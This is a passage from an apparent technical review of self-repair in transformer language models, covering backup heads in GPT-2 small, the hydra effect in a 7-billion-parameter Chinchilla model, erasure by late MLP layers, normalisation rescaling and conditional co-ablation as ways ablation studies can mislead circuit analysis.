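Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found compensation between layers in models trained without it. Earlier, weaker evidence appears in the comments on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a discussion of the paper with three of its authors. One commenter had experimented on GPT-Neo, a model of similar size that another commenter recalled was trained without dropout. On repeated random text, ablating one head made the predictions worse. Ablating three other, similar heads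 made them better, but made them worse if the first head was already ablated. The commenter's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, but less.

Copy suppression offers a different explanation for part of the repair. Head 10.7 improves the intact model's predictions on ordinary text by reducing overconfidence, so the repair may be a by-product of that function. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models (a family of open research models) trained without dropout. They don't claim to know why such heads form. Dropout may still strengthen repair, and it remains a plausible reason for the backup heads that copy names, since nobody had worked out what triggers them.

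### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The knockout also showed that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out components that matter when other components are knocked out. Wang and colleagues responded with three criteria for evaluating a circuit. In these criteria, F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, F(C) is that of a circuit C with every head outside it mean-ablated, and C \ K is C without the set of heads K.

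- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. The circuit and the model must stay alike when they lose the same heads.
- Minimality requires that for every head v in the circuit there is some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each head must make a difference at least once other heads are missing.

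"Interpretability in the Wild" shows why faithfulness isn't enough with a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and joins them with an OR, so either one can produce the behaviour. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete, because removing C₁ from both the candidate circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty while the model still works through C₂. The two circuits together are complete. They are also minimal, because once C₂ is gone, removing any part of C₁ destroys the behaviour.

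The 26-head circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so the reason to include those two classes was completeness, not faithfulness. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while the full circuit passed these tests.

The full circuit then failed a harder test. The circuit has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that made the circuit and the model differ as much as possible. The worst mismatch was 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. (The faithfulness result is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.) The simpler circuit did about as badly. One of the sets contained name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous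 token head 2.2. The sets mix several classes of head, so it is unclear from them what the circuit is missing, but adding eight backups clearly had not accounted for all the ways the model responds to damage.

The backups' inclusion in the circuit also depends on removing other heads first. For six of them, the minimality test first removed the name movers and other backups. For 9.0 and 11.9, it first removed the name movers and the negative heads. Removing either backup then lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the original logit difference. The test also counts changes in the wrong direction. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing name mover 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

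Wang and colleagues describe a complete circuit as one containing all the nodes "used to perform the task", but their formal test can also require nodes that are used only when others are ablated. In context 2 of Model R, B writes 0 unless A is ablated. A circuit consisting of A alone is faithful, but it is incomplete until we add B. Here B is a dormant pathway, a route that could affect the output but carries little or nothing in the unaltered run. The incomplete circuit in the OR example fails the same test even though its missing half was active in the unaltered run, so the test does not distinguish active components from dormant ones.

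Finding a head only after a knockout is therefore not yet evidence that the model uses it on any normal prompt. The small contributions that some backups made before the knockout are evidence of use, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that the heads were responsive all along. But these contributions are far from showing that the backups ever supply most of the answer. Showing that would require an unaltered prompt on which heads such as 10.6 and 10.10 do so and the usual name movers supply little. Sentences that repeat both names are one place to look for such a prompt.

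## The hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar to GPT-2 small's backup heads in a model more than fifty times as large, while studying how it recalls facts. They had set out to automate ablation studies, which led them to look at how the network changed under repeated ablations. Their finding suggests that backup behavior is not peculiar to one small model and one artificial task.

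The model is a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Each of its 32 layers has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP. The prompts are unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". McGrath and colleagues report 1,209 prompts and say they come from Counterfact, a dataset for testing methods that edit facts in models. The Known-Facts corpus that Ahmad and colleagues used also has 1,209 records, so the prompts may come from there instead.

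### Two measures of a layer's importance

Both measures use the centred logit of the token that the intact model ranks first, which is that token's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The IOI task instead uses the difference between the logits of the right answer and a specific wrong one. A layer that raises the logits of all sports by the same amount would raise the centred logit of "baseball" but leave the difference between "baseball" and "football" unchanged. Some of the importance that McGrath and colleagues measured may therefore come from layers that narrow down the type of answer without picking the answer itself.

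The unembedding measure takes what a layer writes at the last token and applies the model's final scoring step to that vector alone. Write aₗ for the vector from attention layer l, w(top) for the vector against which the model scores the top token, w̄ for the average of those scoring vectors over the vocabulary, and σ for the scale of the final normalisation. Then:

direct effect of layer l = aₗ · (w(top) − w̄) / σ

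McGrath and colleagues held σ at its value from the intact run and did the same calculation for the MLP layers.

The ablation measure is the average effect of resample ablation at the last token, with replacements from 15 other prompts in the dataset and every later layer free to respond. If L is the centred logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, then:

total effect of layer l = L(intact) − average of L(layer l replaced)

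McGrath and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their value is negative when ablation does damage. Reversing its sign makes both measures positive when a layer helps.

Each replacement is an output that the layer produces on some prompt, whereas the average used in mean ablation may be unlike anything the layer produces. But a replacement from a prompt with the same answer, such as one about another baseball player, would still promote "baseball", so the method requires most of the other prompts to have different answers.

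McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. If a layer contributes 2.0 directly and a later layer needs its output to contribute another 1.0, ablating the first layer should have a total effect of 3.0. For most layers and prompts, however, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

The direct and total effects also correlated poorly except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, which is unsurprising because their output mostly feeds later layers. In the last few layers, only the direct effect mattered because few layers come after them that could compensate.

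### What happened when they ablated attention layer 18

To find the source of the disagreement, McGrath and colleagues calculated every layer's direct effect in the intact run, then ablated one layer and recalculated all the direct effects.

In their main example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, which had a high direct effect for the prompt in question. Its contribution fell to about zero on average, though the result varied a lot between replacement activations. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more than in the intact run, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They admit that the name fits loosely, since the new contribution usually makes up for only part of the loss.

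The small response in the other attention layers could mean that they don't use layer 18's output. But layer 20 could also be both raising the top token's logit and supplying those layers with the information that layer 18 would have provided. McGrath and colleagues say that distinguishing between these explanations would require ablating several layers together. They called the evidence from such examples "largely anecdotal" and went on to ablate every layer on every prompt.

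### Late MLP layers that push the top token down

The examples also showed a response in the MLP layers. In the intact run, several late MLP layers lower the logit of the top token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promotes the token, these MLP layers lowered the logit less. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which are attention heads, respond to an ablation in much the same way.

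McGrath and colleagues separate the two responses with a toy model in which the output is y = x + f. Here x is the component to ablate, which equals the input u in the intact model, and f is a later component that can respond to it:

- Erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u.

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, so x's total effect is zero. The self-repair rule works like head B in context 2 of Model R, which writes nothing as long as A supplies the answer. Under erasure, f already cancels x in the intact run.

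This difference affects how we should read a small ablation effect. Suppose an attention layer adds 3.0 to the top token's logit, and ablating it shrinks the late MLP layers' contribution from −1.5 to −0.3. Then 1.2 of the suppression is a response to the attention layer, so only 1.8 of its contribution survives to the intact model's output. The ablation measures this net contribution, whereas the direct effect of 3.0 overstates it. If a later attention layer's contribution had instead risen from 0 to 1.2 after the ablation, the logit would again fall by 1.8, but the first layer's full 3.0 would have reached the intact model's output. McGrath and colleagues warn that a layer's direct effect is hard to interpret when later MLP layers will partly undo it.

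Other researchers have since found suppression in intact models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies models that count characters and reports that the final MLP layer of Qwen2.5-3B lowers the probability of the correct count by about 8% on average. The correct count need not be the model's top token, and the result doesn't show whether the suppression weakens after an ablation.

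*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general kind of cancellation on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the one written by the previous layer. The two vectors have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. A layer also corrects more when the previous layer writes more strongly, so ablating the previous layer should weaken the correction. This may be a different mechanism from erasure by late MLP layers, because it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and also involves attention layers.

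### How much the later layers restored

For the full dataset, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all the layers after each ablation:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before), over all later layers

This sum is the quantity r from the two-context test. It increases when a later attention layer promotes the token more or a later MLP layer suppresses it less. When an attention layer is ablated, the sum includes the MLP that follows it in the same transformer block.

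They then fitted a straight line at each layer to predict the compensation on a prompt from the ablated layer's direct effect. The slope is the amount restored per unit of direct effect. In the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a contribution of 2.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers still lowers the logit, but by much less than their direct effects.

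The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Layer 23's direct effect on a given prompt was therefore a good predictor of how much the later layers would compensate, but the 92% is not the share of the damage they repaired. The direct effect was a poor predictor in early and very late layers.

McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the hydra effect, but they also report that almost all the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers reducing their suppression. Later attention layers contributed considerably more when the ablated layer was early in the network. If the hydra effect means that a later attention layer contributes more, as in the example with layers 18 and 20, then the 92%, the study's most precise result, is mainly about erasure. The total effect of layer 23 may then be a fair estimate of its net contribution to the intact model,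 even though it is much smaller than the direct effect.

### Dropout and other explanations

DeepMind trained this model without dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers during training. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that dropout led to the backup heads. It shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and one removed selected heads while the other removed whole layers. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use dropout, and compare how they respond to the same ablations.

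Dropout may even discourage one form of compensation, correction between adjacent layers. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction of this kind in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models and suggest dropout as a possible reason, but they didn't compare models trained with and without it. GPT-2 small does have backup heads, so a model can have one kind of compensation without the other.

It is unclear why a network trained without dropout would learn to withstand ablation. Nobody removes its layers in normal use, so the ability looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would give an advantage to a network that can tolerate the loss. They call this "natural dropout" and emphasise that it needs further research. They also mention superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions,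 as an alternative others have suggested, but don't explain how it would lead to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda later favoured iterative inference, the idea that successive layers refine the same prediction, which would produce self-repair as a side effect.

Erasure is less puzzling because it could reduce overconfidence in the intact model, as copy suppression does. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether it has this effect.

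### Comparing a layer across contexts

Partial compensation can distort a comparison between contexts in either direction. The table illustrates this with made-up figures for one attention layer, and its middle column gives the share that later attention layers restore.

| | Direct effect | Share restored | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 3.0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Context 2 | 3.0 | 80% | 0.6 |
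| Context 3 | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6 |

The layer contributes equally in contexts 1 and 2, but ablating it does more than twice as much damage in context 1. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for a mechanism switch. Between contexts 2 and 3, the layer's contribution falls by more than half, but ablating it does the same damage in both.

Strong compensation makes the comparison especially unreliable. If later layers restore 70% of a layer's contribution in one context and 50% in another, the measured effect rises from 30% of the contribution to 50%, an increase of two-thirds, even though the layer does the same thing in both contexts.

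A constant share would avoid this problem, because every total effect would shrink by the same factor. The close fit at layer 23 suggests that the share is fairly steady there across factual prompts, so comparing two such prompts is probably safer at that layer than at one where the line fits badly. But McGrath and colleagues fitted each line to all the prompts together, so the fit doesn't establish that prompts about sports and geography have the same slope. It also gives no information about tasks other than factual recall.

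McGrath and colleagues point out that ablation still provides some information because the compensation is usually incomplete. They also warn that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation, so ranking components by total effect will tend to underestimate their importance.

McGrath and colleagues studied one model and ablated whole layers, always at the last token of the prompt. They list several open questions, including whether the hydra effect occurs across all the kinds of text in the training data, whether prompt length matters, and what the compensating heads respond to. They also ask whether the same heads compensate in different contexts, which matters to anyone who tries to prevent self-repair by freezing the layers responsible. Suppose attention layer 20 compensates in one context and layer 21 in another. Freezing layer 20 alone would prevent compensation only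 in the first context, and the ablation could then show a difference between the contexts that doesn't exist in the unaltered model.

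## Self-repair of single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used only factual prompts, so they did not test whether later components also compensate for the loss of a single attention head, or whether they do so on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda tested both by ablating heads one at a time in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data. They ran similar tests on smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. They found repair in every model, but the amount varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any particular prompt.

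### Measuring the repair of one head

Rushing and Nanda calculate self-repair from two changes that follow an ablation:

Δlogit = ΔDE + self-repair

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the actual next token in the text, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit. After resample ablation it usually contributes about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then −0.2 = −0.5 + 0.3, and the self-repair is 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution. This is the quantity r from the two-context test, measured for one head on one token.

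If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, the equation would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head. The result is a net figure, so a value of 0.3 could come from 0.5 of repair in some components and 0.2 of breakage in others.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. A head that contributes 1.0 on two tokens in a hundred and nothing on the others has an average direct effect of 0.02, and averaging the repair over all tokens would mostly measure small, unrelated fluctuations. So for each head, the researchers averaged the repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. These averages may not hold for prompts where the head contributes moderately.

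### Repair in the later layers

In all the models, many heads in the later layers had positive average self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount. The amount of repair varied widely among heads in the same layer, and Rushing and Nanda say that no single repaired share, such as 70%, holds for all late heads. They also observe informally that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way.

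Repair may be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated name-copying heads on the IOI task in six Pythia models and compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The rest of the model restored about 0.55 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than the loss, but only about 0.12 in Pythia-12B.

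The amount of self-repair can also change as a single model trains. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies Rushing and Nanda's equation to name mover 9.9 while a model is trained further on the IOI task. The head's self-repair rose steadily and then shifted abruptly.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

In Pythia-1B, Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer, although they had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repair. Each layer of this model runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no heads or MLPs come after the last layer's heads, and only the final normalisation could have done the repair.

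Write S for the scale of the final normalisation in the intact run (σ in the earlier formulas) and S′ for the scale after the ablation. If nothing else responds, then:

new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit from both sides gives the formula in the paper:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, S′ is smaller than S, and the remaining contributions to the logit are scaled up by S/S′. Suppose the logit is 2.5, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.05. The ablation would leave a logit of 2.0 without rescaling, but leaves 2.1 with it. The logit therefore falls by 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.1.

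The stream probably gets shorter because a head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the sum of all the others, particularly when they all promote the same token. Removing that output shortens the sum, and substituting an output from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Ablating another head in the same layer could shorten the stream by about 5%.

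The paper estimates that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, and advises readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. It divides the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect on each token and caps the result between 0 and 100%. Capping can inflate the average. If normalisation restored 60% of the direct effect on one token and made the loss 60% worse on another, the capped average would be 30%, but the uncapped average would be zero. The paper also sometimes describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If half of a head's direct effect is restored in total, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

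Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that the normalisation scale affects a head's measured direct effect on ordinary text. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they measured the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages from The Pile, first with the scale held fixed and then with the scale recalculated after subtracting the head's output. The two measurements differed by 49% of the average effect. They then trained the model to work with a constant scale in place of normalisation, and the difference disappeared. We can't tell from the 49% how often rescaling repairs a loss and how often it makes the loss worse, because the figure counts deviations in both directions.

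Normalisation matters less in some narrower tasks. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, normalisation accounted for only about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response in their experiments to it. One likely reason is that both studies measured the gap between the logits of competing answers. Rescaling by 1.05 adds 0.5 to a logit of 10 but only 0.15 to a gap of 3.

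No component takes over from the ablated head in this kind of repair. Rescaling multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. Experimenters can prevent rescaling by freezing the scale, as Rushing and Nanda recommend. They also advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most.

### Neurons that stop suppressing the answer

The second mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, is a finer-grained version of the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in late MLP layers. If a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Copy suppression produces the same kind of repair in attention heads.

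They looked for such neurons by ablating head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer. On the tokens where that layer repaired the loss most, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run, and it lowered the logit less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole, however, almost always raised that logit in the intact run. A researcher who measured only whole layers might therefore not notice that some neurons suppress the correct token.

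A few neurons can do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron alone restored 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of the cases examined. Rushing and Nanda chose not to calculate anti-erasure's overall share of the repair because small changes to the experiment could change the result considerably. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly respond to an ablation, while the other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive neuron typically suppressed the correct token, so anti-erasure can't explain all the repair in that layer.

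The neurons involved also change with the text. When the researchers listed the ten most responsive neurons on each token for head 10.11, no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. They noticed that the lists often shared neurons within a prompt but differed between prompts. An experimenter may therefore have to freeze different neurons in different contexts.

### How repair varies between prompts

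Ablating single heads did not give more regular results than ablating whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had thought it might because a head is a smaller thing to remove. They plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For heads 22.11 and 20.6, the average showed clear repair, but individual tokens were scattered widely around it. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit. Head 20.14 had sizeable direct effects, so one possible explanation is that later components sometimes replaced nearly all of its contribution.

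On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a head that had been promoting the correct token raised that token's logit. From the ablation alone, we would conclude that the head had been harming the prediction.

Single heads therefore pose the same problem as whole layers when comparing two contexts. If a head contributes 0.5 in both, but self-repair makes up for 20% of its loss in context 1 and 80% in context 2, ablating it does four times as much damage in context 1.

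The final normalisation can produce exactly this result by itself. The table extends the earlier example, with S/S′ equal to 1.05 in both contexts and every other component frozen:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit in the intact run | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Head's direct effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit after ablation, scale frozen | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Logit after ablation, scale free | 2.1 | 8.4 |
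| Loss with the scale free | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share repaired | 20% | 80% |

The contexts differ only in how strongly the rest of the model already predicts the right token. A higher starting logit gives the rescaling more to amplify. If the starting logit were above 10.5, removing the head would raise it. Someone who compared a context where the model is confident with one where it is unsure could easily mistake this difference for a mechanism switch.

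Averaging over many prompts solves only part of the problem. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 on every prompt, and the share repaired varies randomly with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The loss on a single prompt then has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With ten prompts in each context, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of about 0.36, so a gap of 0.7 could arise by chance. With 1,000 prompts in each, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

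But more prompts don't help if the repair depends on something that differs between the contexts, such as the model's confidence, whether the answer already appears in the prompt, or which neurons suppress it. A larger sample then only gives a more precise estimate of a misleading difference. Rushing and Nanda pooled tokens from all kinds of text, so their results show that repair varies a great deal, but not how much of that variation is related to the type of prompt. The same neurons recur within a prompt, which suggests that some of it is.

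Rushing and Nanda are less worried about repair when the aim is to find a circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects would rarely remove them from the list of important components. That is reasonable for a single task but less reassuring when comparing two contexts, because a difference in repair alone could put a head above the cutoff in one and below it in the other. Rushing and Nanda also warn that differences in repair could lead researchers to misclassify borderline components.

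Reporting a head's direct effect in each context alongside the ablation result would expose such a false switch, but only for heads that write directly to the output. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that they studied only the repair of direct effects.

### Backup heads in the intact model

Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even without an ablation. The model may therefore use these heads in some contexts and the usual name movers in others. But they don't say how often this happens or whether the usual name movers are inactive at the time, so the finding doesn't demonstrate a switch.

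They also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. This is consistent with their suggestion that both groups respond to the same signal. But as they point out, the procedure is equivalent to zero-ablating everything between the two groups, so this is another experiment on an ablated network.

Another experiment supports the idea that a head's output can signal that its task is done. When Rushing and Nanda tripled the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium and added it to the head's own input, the head's direct effect fell. Other heads' direct effects rose when they were given their own output, so this can't be a general rule.

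### When components are redundant as a group

Redundancy also causes ablation and gradients to rank components differently. A gradient measures how much a model's error would change if we adjusted a component's weights slightly. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then ranked their 20 components by gradient size and by how much ablating each one reduced accuracy. On lists longer than those in training, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting.

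In the sorting models, Ye identified components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation. Ablating one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8. In one model, accuracy rose slightly when he ablated them one at a time and fell from 73% to zero when he ablated them all. Ye describes the combined damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares the accuracy lost by ablating the whole group with the average loss from ablating one component, and the individual losses would add up to more than 3.1 points.

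Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these components, but the joint ablation suggests that removing them one at a time understates it, since the group was essential. The joint ablation doesn't show whether they all contributed in the intact model or some became important only after others were removed. The effect also varied between models that differed only in their random starting point. In one, removing a single component lowered performance by 9 points on average, and removing the group lowered it by 14. These are small models trained for artificial tasks, and Ye leaves open whether the pattern occurs in pre-trained language models.

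### Recovery from damaged inputs

Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda caution that some self-repair may be an uninteresting consequence of this. But self-repair can occur without removing heads completely. Gupta and colleagues kept ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M running but stored their weights at low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

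Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged the input rather than the network. They trained small attention-only transformers on number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8", then replaced some of the numbers and tested whether the models still predicted the next one correctly. They also tested five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences inserted. The models often still answered correctly, though less often as the damage increased.

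Garg and Beck traced the recovery by running a model on the damaged input and patching in activations from the undamaged one. In the first layer of the larger of their number models, patching a damaged position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers almost all the effect came from patching the final position. The language models showed a similar pattern.

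This doesn't show that self-repair occurs on damaged inputs, and Garg and Beck call the two problems related but distinct. A number sequence with several gaps may still determine the next number, so the model could reach the answer from the remaining numbers by its usual mechanism, with no component compensating for another. To find self-repair, we would need to compare each component's contribution on the clean and damaged inputs and check whether some rise as others fall.

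Garg and Beck also disrupted up to all eight heads in one layer of a number model and found that accuracy on damaged inputs stayed close to normal. They infer that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. But they averaged the result over all the layers they disrupted, so one important layer could go unnoticed. If disrupting one layer in ten lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points and disrupting the others had no effect, the average drop would be only 5 points. Other layers could also have compensated for the disruption, as in any ablation experiment.

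The researchers call the recovery spontaneous because they trained the number models only on clean sequences. However, they trained both models with dropout, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model trained without dropout would recover as well.

Damaged inputs are still a promising place to look for mechanism switches, because the network is unaltered, with no heads removed. If the name movers supplied the answer to a clean IOI sentence and the backup heads supplied it when a name was misspelled, that would be a real switch.

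## Conditional co-ablation: finding the components that matter only after a removal

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by knocking out the name movers and measuring which other heads then had a direct effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues generalize this method. The researcher chooses a primary set of heads already known to matter, then ablates each remaining head twice, once with the primary set in place and once with it removed. The method ranks highest the heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the primary set is removed.

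### The score

Write z for the model's logits over its whole vocabulary, S for the primary set and u for the head under test. Then:

effect of u with S present = z(intact) − z(u removed)
effect of u with S removed = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed)
score of u = E(effect with S removed) − E(effect with S present)

The function E turns about 50,000 logit changes into one number. It first subtracts the average change, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. It then squares what remains and averages the squares. Both averages weight each token by the probability the intact model gave it, so a change to a likely token counts for much more than the same change to an unlikely one. E doesn't use the correct answer, so the method needs no labels.

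Subtracting the first effect removes any importance a head already had, so a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

E squares the changes, so it measures their size but not their direction. A head that does more harm after the removal can score as high as one that does more good. A high score also doesn't mean the head's own output changed. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 can't respond to the loss of the name movers, but ablating them could still have a larger effect after that loss because later components have changed.

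### Two propositions

Proposition 1 concerns what we can learn by measuring each head separately in the intact model. In that model, a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same output, the same gradient (how much a small change in the head would change the model's output) and the same ablation effect, but still differ once the primary set is removed.

For example, suppose Model R also has a head N that always writes 0. In Context 2, with A intact, B and N both write 0. A small increase in either head's output would raise the total by the same amount, and ablating either head changes nothing. Once A is removed, B writes 2, so ablating B lowers the output from 2 to 0. N still writes 0, so ablating it still has no effect.

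The proposition does not rule out other evidence from the intact model, such as which words a head attends to or whether its activity rises and falls with that of the primary heads.

Proposition 2 uses the idea of an interaction, which for two heads is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. In context 2 of Model R, removing A costs 0, removing B costs 0 and removing both costs 2, so the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. The change in B's effect when A is removed is also 2. For a primary set with two heads, A₁ and A₂, the proposition gives:

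change in u's effect = I(u, A₁) + I(u, A₂) + I(u, A₁, A₂)

The last term is the part of the three heads' joint effect that the pairs don't account for. In general, the change in u's effect equals the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of the primary set. This equality is exact and doesn't assume that the network is linear. The three name movers produce seven such terms for each candidate, and one subtraction gives their total.

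But the total doesn't show which name mover a head backs up, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. The proposition also applies to the logit changes before E squares them. If a head's effect goes from −1 to 1, it changes by 2 but its size stays the same.

### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They used the three name movers as the primary set and zero ablation by default, then checked how well the ranking of the other 141 heads picked out the eight documented backups. Their main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is what a random ranking would score on average.

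| How the heads are ranked | Model used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of importance | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation of output size with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

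The main comparison is 0.941 against 0.665, but the measures in the last two rows do about as well as conditional co-ablation, and both come from the intact model. This weakens the case for damaging the model to find these heads. The attention measure requires knowing what a name mover looks like, but the correlation, like conditional co-ablation, requires only the primary set.

The AUC of 0.941 also makes the ranking seem more precise than it is. Four of the eight backups are among the top eight heads, and about six are among the top 20. All the backups are in layers 9 to 11, so a method that favoured late heads would do fairly well, but the AUC is still 0.909 when the candidates come only from those layers.

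The labels themselves come from a knockout, so the test mostly shows that two measurements of a damaged model agree. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names but contribute little directly. Three of them are documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for ablating each head alone.

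The backups' rise in the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how severe the removal is. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, 16 were chosen that most resembled the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal did to the task and in how much it changed the output. When these replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

### How much of the repair the backups account for

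The researchers also measured the direct contribution of each group of heads to the logit difference:

| | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

They attribute the small loss to the backups, but the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, slightly more than the backups' 1.11. Those other heads include the negative name movers, which suppress the correct name less once the name movers are removed. The backups also contributed 0.57 before the removal, so as a group they were not fully dormant.

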